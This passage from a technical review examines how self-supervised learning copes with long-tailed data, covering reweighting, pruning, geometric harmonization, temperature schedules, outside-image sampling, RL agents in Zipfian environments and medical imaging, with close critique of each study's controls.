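where f(x_i) is the image's feature vector and K is a Gaussian bump of width h. The sum is large when many images have similar features, so images in crowded regions get small weights. On ImageNet-LT, Liu and colleagues set α to 0.5, which gives an image in a region a hundred times sparser ten times the weight. On CIFAR-10 they set it to 1.2, which makes the factor about 250.

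A second round of training, based on sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), then uses the image weights. SAM looks for network weights around which the loss stays low, because networks in such flat regions tend to generalise better. At each step it moves the network's weights a short distance in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and applies that gradient to the original weights. Reweighted SAM chooses the direction with the weighted loss, so it tests flatness mainly on rare images. The gradient still comes from the ordinary loss, in which every image counts equally.

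The CIFAR-10 columns below show linear-probe accuracy with SimSiam. The ImageNet-LT column shows average accuracy with MoCo v2 after fine-tuning on birds, cars, aircraft and pets.

| Pretraining | CIFAR-10, five common and five rare classes | CIFAR-10, gradual decline (r = 0.01) | ImageNet-LT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced data, ordinary SSL | 85.8% | 82.0% | 80.2% |
| Skewed data, ordinary SSL | 84.3% | 81.4% | 80.3% |
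| Skewed data, SAM | 84.7% | 82.1% | 80.9% |
| Skewed data, reweighted SAM | 85.6% | 82.7% | 81.4% |

In the first column (labelled r = 0.02), the skew lowered the score by 1.5 points and reweighted SAM recovered 1.3 of them. In the second, reweighted SAM gained more than twice as many points as the skew had removed, and in the third it gained 1.1 points although the skew had not lowered the score. Some of the benefit must therefore be general regularisation. Plain SAM, which does not take rarity into account, still gained 0.4 to 0.7 points.

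That leaves 0.5 to 0.9 points for the rarity weights, not much more than the spread between repeated evaluations. Liu and colleagues did not run reweighted SAM on balanced data, so part of this remainder may not be due to skew.

Reweighted SAM also reduced overfitting on the rare classes. The gap between the loss on new images and on training images fell from 0.081 to 0.066, compared with 0.037 after balanced pretraining. The method removed about a third of the excess overfitting but recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, which again suggests that it improved something besides rare-class overfitting.

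### Using pruning to find forgettable images

Earlier work on supervised classifiers found that pruning, which sets a network's smallest weights to zero, damages predictions most on rare and unusual images. Jiang and colleagues used this effect during training in their method, self-damaging contrastive learning (SDCLR).

At the start of each epoch, SDCLR makes a pruned copy of the current network, removing 90% of the weights for CIFAR and 30% for ImageNet. One view of each image goes through the full network and the other through the pruned copy, and SimCLR's loss pulls the two outputs together. Pruning changes the features of well-learned images little, so training on them proceeds much as usual. When pruning removes what the network had learned about an image, the two outputs differ, which raises the loss and gives the image more influence on the next update. The two networks share the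 weights that remain after pruning, so the copy changes during training.

Pruning seems to pick out rarer images. On long-tailed CIFAR-100, the 1% of test images it affected most came mainly from medium and rare classes. Focal loss, a simpler method that gives more weight to any image with a high loss, lowered accuracy from 47.3% to 46.5%. Jiang and colleagues suspect that random cropping and recolouring affect an image's loss too much for the loss to show whether the image is rare.

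SDCLR's gains were large on the CIFAR datasets, but with full labels they did not look much like rebalancing:

| Dataset and labels for the probe | Common classes, SimCLR → SDCLR | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, all labels | 78.2% → 86.4% | 71.4% → 76.2% | 75.6% → 82.0% |
| CIFAR-10, 1% | 76.1% → 76.6% | 54.2% → 62.8% | 67.1% → 70.5% |
| CIFAR-100, all labels | 50.1% → 58.5% | 43.4% → 52.1% | 47.1% → 55.5% |
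| CIFAR-100, 1% | 30.7% → 29.7% | 16.0% → 20.6% | 23.0% → 25.3% |
| 100 ImageNet classes, all labels | 69.5% → 70.1% | 59.7% → 60.9% | 65.5% → 66.5% |

With full labels, SDCLR improved the common classes of CIFAR-10 more than the rare ones. On CIFAR-100 it improved every group by about eight points, for an average gain of 8.4 points. Undoing all the damage to the rare classes would have raised the average by only about one point, so most of the gain must be a general improvement. The results with 1% of the labels are better evidence that SDCLR repairs damage from skewed data, because nearly all of the gain was in the medium and rare classes.

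Jiang and colleagues also ran SDCLR on balanced data, where it gained 0.4 points on the full CIFAR-10 and 3.5 on the full CIFAR-100. They attribute these gains to hidden imbalance, since some classes are harder than others even when all have the same number of images. That may be right, but it makes the claim that SDCLR corrects for imbalance hard to refute, because a gain on either kind of data would support it.

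The control also uses more data. The full CIFAR datasets have 50,000 images and the long-tailed versions have fewer than 13,000, so SDCLR's larger gain on skewed data may be due to the smaller dataset size. Jiang and colleagues had balanced datasets of the smaller size, but they report only SimCLR's results on them.

Much of SDCLR's gain over SimCLR also disappeared when training used labels. RIDE, a method designed for skewed labels, reached 49.1% accuracy on CIFAR-100 without pretraining, 50.0% when it started from a network pretrained with SimCLR, and 50.6% when it started from one pretrained with SDCLR. SDCLR's advantage over SimCLR was 0.6 points, compared with 8.4 points in the linear probe.

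Liao and colleagues later gave a theoretical reason why pruning could help. In their model of contrastive training, neurons that specialise in a rare feature end up with small weights, so pruning removes them first. This raises the loss on images with that feature. The pruning is temporary, so the removed neurons still receive the resulting updates and their weights grow.

Liao and colleagues prove that the limit on a rare feature's strength then no longer depends on the feature's frequency. The guaranteed minimum number of neurons specialising in that feature also becomes much larger. In the earlier example, where one of 100 features is half as common as the most common one, this minimum rises from about m divided by 100 million to m divided by 100, ignoring constants. The proof assumes that pruning removes only neurons for the single rarest feature, which a fixed pruning rate would not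 ensure in practice.

On CIFAR-10, pruning raised accuracy by 0.6 points at r = 1, 5.7 at r = 0.1, 8.0 at r = 0.02 and 7.1 at r = 0.01. Pruning therefore seems to correct for imbalance, since it helps little when the classes are balanced. But the 90.9% accuracy at r = 1 is about what SimCLR reaches on the full dataset, so these comparisons probably also mix skew with dataset size. At r = 0.01, the gap between the most common and rarest fifths of the classes barely changed, from 5.7 to 5.6 points, but on CIFAR-100 it narrowed from 7.1 to 4.4.

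### Equal room for groups of unequal size

*Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* proposes spreading categories evenly through the feature space, whereas contrastive losses spread individual images. For example, if two-dimensional features lay on a circle, each of three bird species would get a third of the circle, whether that species had 900 images or 10.

The method, Geometric Harmonization (GH), fixes a set of directions in feature space with the same angle between every pair (100 directions by default). Training begins with an ordinary SSL method. GH then repeats four steps:

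1. It measures what share of the images currently belongs to each direction.
2. It assigns every image to the directions as a soft label, keeping the total for each direction equal to the measured share.
3. It trains the encoder to predict these labels, which pulls each image towards its assigned direction, while the original SSL loss continues.
4. It updates the shares and labels as the features change.

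Unlike SwAV, GH lets clusters differ in size and equalises the space between them. On CIFAR-100 with r = 0.01, SimCLR scored 50.7%, SimCLR with SwAV's clustering 52.2%, and SimCLR with GH 54.0%. Forcing GH's clusters to be equal in size reduced its score to 53.1%.

This is a more direct test of the uniform cluster prior than most, since the rest of the method stayed the same. The prior lowered performance by 0.9 points here, but it also lowered it by about 1.0 at r = 0.1, where equal sizes should have fit much better. Equal sizes may suit a network's natural groupings badly whatever the class frequencies are. Consistent with this, setting the group sizes to the true class frequencies worked less well than measuring them from the features. Assran and colleagues, however, had found that PMSN worked best with the true frequencies.

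GH's gains went more clearly to rare classes than SDCLR's did:

| Dataset | Common classes, SimCLR → with GH | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, r = 0.01 | 55.0% → 57.4% | 47.7% → 52.1% | 50.7% → 54.0% |
| ImageNet-LT | 41.7% → 41.5% | 31.8% → 35.8% | 36.7% → 38.3% |
| Places-LT (scenes) | 32.0% → 32.5% | 35.6% → 36.1% | 33.6% → 34.3% |

In the ImageNet-LT row, accuracy rose by four points on the rare classes and barely changed on the common ones, as it should in a successful repair. On Places-LT, accuracy was higher on the rare classes than on the common ones even before the repair, because the common scenes happen to be harder to recognise. The gap between common and rare classes can therefore make the effect of imbalance look larger or smaller than it is, unless a run on balanced data shows how hard the classes are.

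The ImageNet-LT result also depends on a weak baseline. With full labels for the probe, SimCLR reached 37.9% in this study and 56.9% in Jiang and colleagues', although both used a ResNet-50 and the same dataset. The weaker network was almost ten points less accurate on rare classes than on common ones, compared with only two points for the stronger network. GH therefore had much more room to improve on its baseline here than it would have had in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, and some of the baseline's weakness may come from how the network was trained, not from the skew alone.

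GH improved SimSiam, BYOL and Barlow Twins about as much as it improved contrastive methods. Those three methods do not push different images apart, so spreading images evenly cannot fully explain the gains.

Rebalancing again helped only slightly after the networks were trained on skewed labels. The researchers fine-tuned each network with logit adjustment, which corrects the class scores for class frequency. On ImageNet-LT, the networks reached 48.3% from random weights, 51.1% after SimCLR and 51.7% after SimCLR with GH. On CIFAR-100, they reached 46.6%, 49.8% and 50.8%, in the same order. Pretraining with SimCLR added about three points, and rebalancing it with GH added one point or less.

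### Changing the temperature during training

*Temperature Schedules for Self-Supervised Contrastive Methods on Long-Tail Data* (Kukleva, Böhle and colleagues, 2023) changed only τ, the temperature constant in SimCLR's loss. If one negative has a similarity of 0.9 to the current image and another has a similarity of 0.1, the closer one counts about 3,000 times as much at τ = 0.1, so training concentrates on separating each image from its nearest neighbours. At τ = 1, the closer one counts only 2.2 times as much, so the many distant images dominate the loss and training separates whole groups.

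Kukleva and colleagues argue that common classes benefit from grouping and rare ones do not, because a rare image's neighbours mostly belong to other classes. They tested this on long-tailed CIFAR-10 by setting the temperature τ to 1 for images of the five common classes and 0.1 for images of the five rare ones, which separated the classes better. That test required some knowledge of the labels, but their actual method doesn't, because it raises and lowers τ for all images in a smooth cycle. Training therefore alternates between grouping similar images and telling individual images apart, with no extra computation.

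*Combating Representation Learning Disparity with Geometric Harmonization* reports that the schedule raised SimCLR's accuracy on CIFAR-100 from 50.7% to 52.0% at r = 0.01. Rare classes gained 2.4 points and common ones 0.6. Adding the schedule to GH raised accuracy by only 0.1 points at that skew, so the two seem to fix much the same problem.

### The same corrections on balanced data

The GH study is the most useful source for controls, because the researchers ran several corrections on both skewed and balanced CIFAR-100. Besides SDCLR, focal loss and GH, they tested Divide and Contrast, which trains separate networks on different parts of the data and then combines them, and Boosted Contrastive Learning (BCL), which looks for images that the network is slow to memorise and alters them more strongly. The table shows each method's gain over SimCLR, in points:

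| Correction | Skewed data (r = 0.01) | Balanced data | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Focal loss | +0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| Divide and Contrast | +1.8 | +1.0 | 0.8 |
| SDCLR | +2.2 | −1.3 | 3.4 |
| GH | +3.2 | −0.3 | 3.6 |
| BCL | +5.7 | +2.4 | 3.3 |

(The differences come from unrounded figures.) BCL had the highest accuracy on skewed data, but its gain on balanced data was more than two-fifths as large as its gain on skewed data. For Divide and Contrast, it was more than half as large. GH's gain was the most specific to skewed data. Across the five methods the researchers added it to, including the other four in the table, GH raised accuracy by an average of 2.3 points on skewed data and 0.1 on balanced data.

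SDCLR helped much less here than its inventors, Jiang and colleagues, reported. They found gains of 8.4 points on skewed CIFAR-100 and 3.5 on balanced CIFAR-100, whereas here it gained 2.2 points on the skewed data and lost 1.3 on the balanced. On ImageNet-LT, SDCLR was 0.4 points worse than SimCLR in the GH study. Its benefit evidently depends a lot on the training settings or the strength of the SimCLR baseline.

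Three quite different corrections all ended up with a difference of about 3.4 points. This could be the true effect of the skew, but it is well above the one point that repairing the rare classes should have added. The likely reason is dataset size. The skewed dataset had 10,847 images and the balanced one 50,000, and all three methods may help more when images are scarce. Running each correction on a balanced dataset as small as the skewed one would separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did so.

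### Adding images near the sparse groups

Without labels, researchers don't know which images to add to rebalance a dataset, so they have tried to find sparse regions of feature space and fill them with images from an outside collection. *Unsupervised Contrastive Learning Using Out-Of-Distribution Data for Long-Tailed Dataset* (2025) does this with images that need not show any of the dataset's classes.

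The method first groups the long-tailed images by their features. It avoids ordinary k-means because that tends to place most cluster centres among the common classes. It then scores each cluster by how dissimilar its images are to their nearest neighbours, assuming that rare classes lie in sparse regions. From a budget of 10,000 outside images, it gives more to the sparse clusters, choosing the images closest to each cluster's centre. It repeats the selection every 25 or 50 epochs as the features change.

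Besides adding the new images, the method changes training in two ways. It counts an image's nearest neighbours as further positive examples, so the loss no longer pushes similar images apart. It then adds a second stage that trains on the original images alone, using the first network to select which pairs to pull together or push apart.

On CIFAR-10 with r = 0.01, a linear probe gave these results:

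| Pretraining | Rare classes | All |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, skewed data | 70.2% | 75.3% |
| SimCLR, balanced data of the same size | 82.3% | 84.6% |
| Outside images, earlier method (COLT) | 80.8% | 83.2% |
| Outside images, improved selection | 82.6% | 84.7% |
| Full method | 87.4% | 90.3% |
| Full method with altered copies instead of outside images | 82.1% | 86.2% |

Adding outside images with the improved selection brought SimCLR almost exactly to its result with balanced training data, both for rare classes and on average. The two changes to training added another 5.6 points. Those changes would probably help on balanced data too, but the researchers did not test this. On CIFAR-100, the skew had lowered SimCLR's result by only 0.8 points, while the full method raised it by 14.7, so hardly any of that gain can come from undoing the effect of the skew.

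In the last row of the table, the researchers evened out the clusters without new images, using flipped, cropped, rotated, recoloured or blurred copies of existing ones, and the method still gained 10.8 of its 14.9 points. By contrast, when Assran and colleagues sampled rare iNaturalist species more often, accuracy fell by almost six points. They repeated images without otherwise improving training, and iNaturalist's rarest species have far fewer photographs than the 50 in CIFAR-10's rarest class.

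Tests on two larger datasets include a control that the CIFAR experiments lack, in which the same method adds outside images at random:

| Outside images | 100 ImageNet classes, rare | All | Places-LT, rare | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 62.7% | 70.0% | 50.5% | 45.5% |
| COLT | 66.6% | 72.2% | 50.5% | 46.4% |
| Full method | 69.8% | 74.4% | 51.6% | 47.8% |

Jiang and colleagues' SimCLR reached 65.5% on the 100 ImageNet classes with no outside images. If the two studies are comparable, random images added about 4.5 points and COLT's targeting another 2.2, so much of the benefit of extra data came from having more of it. Targeting added four points on the rare ImageNet classes. But the outside images came from ImageNet-R, a set of drawings, sculptures and other renditions of ImageNet classes, so some may have shown the rare classes themselves. On Places-LT, COLT's targeting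 did not help the rare classes, and its small gain came from the other classes.

Another approach is to create the missing images. Laitenberger and colleagues identify the under-represented parts of a collection and generate data for them.

### Naturally skewed and web images

All of the balanced comparisons above use datasets that people had already sorted into classes. Kukleva and colleagues point out that this sorting may help SSL even when training doesn't use the labels. ImageNet's creators chose similar numbers of photographs for each of 1,000 categories, which affects what an encoder can learn from the images. Pretraining on images taken straight from the web lacks this advantage.

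Divide and Contrast, an early attempt to deal with this, was developed in 2021 for large uncurated collections. Its modest results on CIFAR-100 may be a poor guide to its performance on such data. Other early work pretrained on very large sets of web images, but Liu and colleagues note that this work did not explicitly study imbalance.

The GH researchers tried their correction on CC3M, a set of about three million captioned web images, using only the images. The skew in this data was not deliberately introduced. After fine-tuning, the correction raised accuracy from 52.1% to 53.4% on ImageNet and from 53.2% to 54.9% on average over five sets of birds, dogs, cars and aircraft. It also raised the object detection score from 31.7 to 32.7. The gains are consistent, but CC3M has no balanced counterpart, so the experiment cannot show how much of the improvement comes from correcting the skew.

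They also tested a naturally skewed collection of 160,000 photographs of marine organisms. The largest of its 60 classes has 16,761 images and the smallest has 14 (r = 0.0008). Average accuracy rose only from 44.0% to 44.8%, but accuracy on the rare classes rose 2.8 points while accuracy on the common ones fell 0.4. This pattern is close to the one on ImageNet-LT and is hard to explain as a general improvement in training.

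## Agents trained on Zipfian experience

All the experiments so far used fixed collections of images. An agent that learns by acting faces a similar problem, because it may meet some objects or tasks thousands of times and others hardly ever. In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment and receives a reward when it succeeds. Training then makes the actions that led to reward more likely.

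Chan and colleagues tested whether SSL helps such an agent in situations it has rarely met. They were encouraged by the clustering argument and by earlier SSL work on photographs, medical scans and driving data. They found gains on rare objects, but the gains were modest and the experiments small.

### The skew in what infants see

One motivation for the study was head-camera video of infants. Clerkin, Hart and colleagues (2017), in *Real-world visual statistics and infants' first-learned object names*, had eight infants aged about nine months wear cameras at home, and paid people to name the objects in 5,775 images from 147 mealtimes. Of the 745 kinds of object, seven appeared in more than 1,000 images each and made up 33% of everything reported, while more than three-quarters appeared in 25 images or fewer. Yang, Sepuri and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing the visual representation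 of objects from the child's view*, found the same pattern in 868 hours of video from 31 children. Faces are skewed too, with three people accounting for about 80% of the faces an infant sees in the first year, according to *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?*.

Skew also occurs within a category, where it may be useful. Ramirez, Clerkin and colleagues (2025), in *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets*, found that on average 48% of an infant's mealtime sightings of a category were of a single object, such as the infant's own cup. They trained three small networks on sets with a similar skew and on sets in which every object was equally common. The networks trained on the skewed sets were slightly better at recognising new objects from the same categories. But these networks learned from labels, and every category was equally frequent, so the result doesn't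 show how SSL handles rare categories.

### Three environments with a long tail

Chan and colleagues built three environments with Zipfian distributions. A larger exponent (the power to which the rank is raised) means a steeper skew.

In Zipf's Playroom, the agent moves around a simulated 3D room containing three objects from a set of 50 and receives a written instruction. In the lifting task, it has to pick up the object named in the instruction. In the putting task, it also has to put the object in the right place.

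Zipf's Gridworld is a simpler 2D world with 20 maps, each containing 20 objects. A picture in the corner of the agent's view shows which object to find. The layout and starting point of each map never change, so the agent can succeed by memorising a route. Some maps appear much more often than others, as do some targets within each map.

Zipf's Labyrinth consists of 30 existing 3D tasks, including mazes, laser tag and memory tests. Chan and colleagues trained agents with the tasks in their original order of frequency ("forward") and again with the order reversed, in case the results depended on which tasks were rare.

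The exponents produce very different amounts of skew:

| Environment | Exponent | Share of the most common item | Combined share of the rarest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 3 | 83% | 0.009% |
| Playroom, putting | 2 | 62% | 0.3% |
| Gridworld (map and target together) | 2 for each | 39% | 0.005% |
| Labyrinth | 1 | 25% | 5.5% |

The Playroom figures are for drawing a single object. In lifting, the most common object has a weight of 1 and all 50 weights add up to about 1.2, so it is drawn 83% of the time. One of the ten rarest objects comes up about once in 11,000 draws. These ten appear more often than that because the three objects in a room must be different. If the environment draws the three one after another, about one room in 600 contains at least one of the ten rarest.

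Chan and colleagues say these exponents are within the range of many real-world skews, but most are steeper than the skew in the infant data. There, the seventh most common kind of object has over 1,000 images and roughly the 186th has 25 or fewer, a decline that corresponds to an exponent of about 1.1. Labyrinth's exponent is the closest to that.

They tested each agent on the skewed training distribution, on all items equally often, and on the rarest 20% equally often. The results for their standard agent, which used an RL algorithm called IMPALA, show why separate tests are needed. It succeeded in 99.9% of lifting episodes under the training distribution, in 65% when all objects were equally common, and in 59% when the objects came only from the ten rarest. Lifting one of the room's three objects at random would succeed 33% of the time.

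### Reconstruction as an extra loss

The agent had no separate pretraining stage. Chan and colleagues added SSL as a second loss, which the agent minimised while learning from rewards:

loss = RL loss + image reconstruction loss + text reconstruction loss

At each step, an encoder turns the current image and instruction into features, and a memory network combines them with its memory of earlier steps. The agent uses the resulting memory state to choose its action. Two other networks are trained to reconstruct the current image and the instruction from the same state, and training also uses their errors to adjust the encoder and memory network. Gridworld has no written instructions, so only the image reconstruction loss applies there.

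Reconstruction might help with rare objects because rewards carry little information. An episode in the Playroom ends with a single 1 or 0, whereas reconstruction gives the agent a detailed error at every step, even when it passes an object it hasn't been told to lift. Reconstructing the text also encourages the agent to keep the name of an unfamiliar target in memory. It doesn't show the agent which object has that name, so it isn't equivalent to providing labels.

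Reconstruction resembles MAE more than the joint-embedding methods used in most image studies, although none of the agent's input is masked. Reconstruction isn't a clustering method, so these experiments do not test the reasoning about clusters that encouraged Chan and colleagues to try SSL.

### Gains on rare items and on all items

The table compares the standard agent with the same agent plus reconstruction. Playroom and Gridworld scores are success rates, and Labyrinth scores are percentages of human performance.

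| Environment | Rare items, without → with | All items equally, without → with |
|---|---|---|
| Playroom, lifting | 59% → 66% | 65% → 64% |
| Playroom, putting | 49% → 58% | 62% → 68% |
| Gridworld | 24% → 29% | 69% → 80% |
| Labyrinth, forward | 32% → 34% | 31% → 37% |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 35% → 36% | 31% → 30% |

The lifting results are the best evidence that reconstruction helps rare items in particular. Performance rose seven points on rare objects but fell one point on average over all objects, and both agents had reached 99.9% on the training distribution. Better performance on common objects therefore can't explain the gain.

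In the putting task, performance rose by nine points on rare objects and by six on all objects, so a large part of the benefit was not specific to rare objects. The task also tests whether the agent can combine skills. During training, the agent practised lifting all 50 objects but putting only the ten most common, so putting a rare object required two skills that it had never needed together.

Most of the gain from reconstruction in Gridworld was probably a general improvement in learning. Scores rose by 5 points on rare items and 11 points on all items. Chan and colleagues report these gains as relative improvements of 20% and 16%, which makes the gain on rare items look larger. Reconstruction eliminated about a third of the failures on all items but only 7% of those on rare items. It also raised the score on the training distribution from 85.1% to 98.9%, so the standard agent had not fully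 learned even the common cases.

SSL changed performance little on Labyrinth's rare tasks. Chan and colleagues suggest this is because telling objects apart matters less in Labyrinth. The milder skew may be another reason, since the six rarest tasks still made up 5.5% of training. The standard agent did no worse on those six than on the average task, so there was no obvious shortfall for SSL to correct.

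### The failure of BYOL

Chan and colleagues also adapted BYOL, the joint-embedding method that uses a predictor to avoid collapse. On rare items, the BYOL agent's success rate was 53% in lifting, six points below the standard agent, and 50% in putting, where the two agents were about equal. In Gridworld, its success rate on rare items was 3%, compared with 24% for the standard agent. In the reversed Labyrinth, the BYOL agent reached 5% of human performance even on the training distribution, so it had barely learned the common tasks either.

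They suggest that the method may have failed because they used a simplified version, which did not require features to be consistent over time and used no image alterations chosen for these environments. That is plausible, so the result is weak evidence against joint-embedding methods. Still, the study found no benefit from the family of methods that had seemed most robust on photographs.

### How much three runs can show

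Each score comes from the median of three training runs. In the Playroom, rare-object scores with image and text reconstruction were 66% ± 4 in lifting and 58% ± 4 in putting, against 59% ± 2 and 49% ± 4 without it. The published ranges don't overlap in either task. With image reconstruction alone, the ranges do overlap in lifting (62% ± 6), putting (55% ± 10) and Gridworld (29% ± 7, against 24% ± 4).

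Even the ranges that don't overlap are less informative than they appear. The ± figure is the median absolute deviation, which for three runs is the distance from the middle run to the nearer of the other two. The remaining run could be much further away without changing the ± figure.

The Gridworld result is fragile for another reason. Its rare test has only 16 combinations, four targets on each of four maps. The layouts never change, so an agent will tend either to know a route or not. Learning one more route would raise the score by about six points, more than the whole gain from reconstruction.

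Chan and colleagues chose the training settings by informal manual search. They looked only at scores on the skewed training distribution, so they did not tune the agents to the test on rare cases. An informal search can still favour one method by chance, and they acknowledge that V-MPO, another RL algorithm in the study, may have been poorly tuned.

Replacing the agent's LSTM memory, a standard recurrent network, with a Transformer is a rough test of whether the results are consistent. With the Transformer, reconstruction raised the rare score from 46% to 52% in lifting and from 22% to 23% in Gridworld, but lowered it from 43% to 36% in putting. In the forward Labyrinth, reconstruction raised the score from 5% to 29%, still below the 32% that the LSTM agent scored without reconstruction. The Labyrinth gain seems to come more from improving an agent that was training badly than from a specific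 benefit for rare tasks.

The researchers call the benefits on the rarest items "modest, inconsistent" and warn against over-interpreting differences between their RL baselines. A relative gap can't be calculated from their results, because they don't include agents trained with and without SSL on a uniform version of each environment. Like the earlier experiments that applied SSL before training on skewed labels, the study tests whether SSL helps when the data is already skewed.

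A method other than SSL also helped. Prioritised replay, which repeats surprising experiences more often, raised another RL agent's score on rare objects in the putting task from 36% to 44%. Reconstruction improved the standard agent's score by about the same amount.

Supervised learning also failed on rare objects. Chan and colleagues trained an RL agent to approach one of two objects and a supervised classifier to say whether the named object was on the left or right. Both were perfect under the training distribution, but on rare objects the agent scored 66% and the classifier 64%, where chance is 50%. The researchers did not add SSL to either model.

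### A later test with an episodic memory

Fernandes, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) appear to have run the only later test of SSL in these environments, in *Momentum Boosted Episodic Memory for Improving Learning in Long-Tailed RL Environments*. They used a Gridworld with 10 maps and 10 objects, a Labyrinth with six tasks, and a new environment, 3DWorld, in which the agent searches for coloured boxes. The Zipf exponent was 2 in all three.

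They compared image reconstruction with an episodic memory, a store of past situations that the agent can consult in later episodes. They also added a contrastive loss to the agent with the memory. The table gives median accuracy on the rarest cases over three runs:

| Environment | Standard agent | With image reconstruction | With episodic memory | With memory and contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
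| Gridworld | 0.0% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 25.1% |
| Labyrinth, forward | 5.0% | 8.7% | 23.1% | 27.5% |
| Labyrinth, reversed | 4.1% | 9.6% | 16.7% | 18.8% |
| 3DWorld | 33.3% | 37.1% | 42.6% | 43.0% |

Reconstruction helped in three of the four comparisons, by 3.7 to 5.5 points. It also raised accuracy on all cases by 3.0 to 4.8 points, so the benefit was again mostly not specific to rare cases. Episodic memory helped rare cases much more, and adding the contrastive loss to it made little difference except in the forward Labyrinth.

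The contrastive loss was more useful for deciding what to remember. Fernandes and colleagues' full method tracked how each situation's loss changed during training, as BCL does for images, and stored the situations that seemed rare. This raised accuracy on the rarest cases to 32.2% in the forward Labyrinth, 25.3% in the reversed Labyrinth and 55.6% in 3DWorld. Accuracy on those cases in Gridworld stayed at 25.2%.

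These results are not a replication. Fernandes and colleagues could not reproduce the original Gridworld scores with 20 maps and 20 objects, and they had less computing power. Their smaller Gridworld has only four combinations in its rare test. As they varied their method's settings, accuracy on the rare cases was always close to 0%, 25%, 50% or 75%, which suggests that the agent had learned the routes for none, one, two or three of the four combinations.

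Other later work has studied skewed experience without testing SSL. *Fundamental Tradeoffs in Learning with Prior Information* (2023) used a version of Gridworld to derive limits on performance when an agent's assumptions about the skew are wrong. In robotics, *Beyond the Majority* (2026) found that on rare tasks, policies trained on long-tailed demonstrations were four times as likely to fail while approaching the target as policies trained on the full, balanced set. *Evidence-Guided Counterfactual Learning for Long-Tailed Robotic Policies* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) traced some failures to robots falling back on the actions of common tasks when they lacked the visual evidence a rare task required.

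SSL has become central to agents that learn a world model, a network that predicts how the environment will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) describes reconstruction as the most widely adopted SSL strategy for such agents, and notes that in one prominent example, DreamerV3, reconstruction shapes the features more than the reward does. Neither Chan and colleagues nor Fernandes and colleagues tested an agent of this kind. Reconstruction might matter more in one than it does as an addition to IMPALA.

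## Controlled comparisons in medical imaging

Controlled studies of medical scans have given less favourable results for self-supervised learning (SSL) than the earlier work that helped encourage Chan and colleagues to try SSL in agents. In the most thorough comparison, supervised learning was usually more accurate than SSL and lost less accuracy when the classes were imbalanced. Liu and colleagues had found SSL more robust on photographs.

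### What makes medical images different

Specialists have to label medical images, so labelled collections often contain hundreds or thousands of images, not millions. The sign of disease may also occupy only a small part of the image. Zhang, Zheng and Gu, who also criticised Yang and Xu's theorem, point out that random cropping or blurring can remove a lesion altogether. They add that anatomy looks similar across patients. Contrastive methods have to tell different patients' images apart, and this similarity may lead them to rely on trivial differences.

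Many medical tasks have only two classes, often of very different sizes. The medical datasets in *A Tale of Two Classes* (Mildenberger et al., 2025), for example, are naturally two-class and skewed. Zhang and colleagues note that healthy people far outnumber patients in clinical examinations. With two classes, r determines the split, so r = 0.11 always means 90% to 10%. It doesn't show which class is rare, though, and a shortage of healthy people can have a different effect from a shortage of patients.

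Most of these studies report AUC (the area under the ROC curve), which is the probability that a model scores a randomly chosen diseased case higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 50%, whatever the proportion of diseased cases.

### Lung nodules with more and less skewed labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether SSL pretraining helps when the labels are skewed. Their models classified small cubes cut from chest CT scans as real lung nodules (the rare class) or false alarms. The pretraining was the same throughout and used 623 scans from a public collection, LUNA 2016. They then fine-tuned on labelled sets with r between 0.025 and 0.15 and compared each result with the same network trained from random weights.

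The paper lists three set sizes, 5,000, 10,000 and 150,000, but the largest was almost certainly 15,000. A later table gives 15,000, and a set of 150,000 with r = 0.15 would need about 19,600 nodule cubes, when the training data had only 7,931. Those 7,931 cubes probably came from fewer than 800 real nodule locations, because the researchers enlarged the rare class tenfold with rotated, shifted and flipped copies.

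Pretraining raised accuracy on the rare class at intermediate values of r. It made little difference when the labels were closer to balanced, and it did worse than random initialization at the most extreme skew. Accuracy on the frequent class changed by less than 0.5% throughout.

Zhang and colleagues attribute the harm at extreme skew to the combined effect of two biases. Scans contain mostly normal tissue, so pretraining yields features suited to frequent cases. Fine-tuning would normally correct this bias, but severely skewed labels carry too little information about the rare class and make the bias worse. The experiment can't confirm the part about pretraining, because it varied only the skew in the labels and every network had the same pretraining data.

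The choice of methods may also have contributed. The tests used Model Genesis, which restores distorted patches, and PCRL, which combines restoration with a contrastive loss. On the full nodule task, Model Genesis had a lower AUC than random weights (98.0% against 98.5%), while SimCLR reached 99.3% and BYOL 99.5%. SimCLR and BYOL might have held up better at extreme skew, but the researchers did not test them there.

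### Resampling removes the harm

A second experiment with the same task makes the pretrained features look less guilty. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned again, this time drawing nodules and false alarms equally often. The table shows changes in recall, the share of real nodules that the network finds, averaged over the three dataset sizes:

| r | Gain from resampling alone | Further change with Model Genesis | Further change with PCRL |
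|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | +36.3 points | +16.1 | +13.9 |
| 0.05 | +45.5 | +3.9 | −3.8 |
| 0.1 | +45.2 | −2.3 | −5.5 |

With resampling, SSL helped most when the imbalance was greatest, where it had done harm without resampling. The pretraining data had not changed, so the features must have contained useful information about nodules that fine-tuning on skewed labels did not use. At r = 0.01, pretraining also raised AUC in all six comparisons, by 2.0 to 12.6 points, so the higher recall did not come simply from calling more things nodules.

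Resampling alone helped far more than adding SSL to it did, and at r = 0.1 pretraining lowered recall on average. Zhang and colleagues therefore recommend combining the two only when the imbalance is severe and data is scarce, and otherwise using resampling alone.

### Rare tissue in segmentation

The pattern was similar in segmentation, where a network outlines a structure in a scan. Segmentation was scored by the Dice coefficient, which measures the overlap between the network's outline and the correct one. In liver scans, tumour tissue was the rare class, with a tumour-to-liver ratio of about 0.047. Pretraining improved the outlines of tumours more clearly than those of livers.

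The second segmentation test is weaker evidence because it defines rarity by difficulty. Hazy nodules are rarer than solid ones and harder to outline, so Zhang and colleagues treated every nodule with a Dice score below 0.4 as belonging to the rare class. If the scores came from the baseline network, that group would include a disproportionate number of nodules that the network segmented badly by chance, and some of those scores would improve after any retraining, with or without SSL.

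### What the error bounds imply

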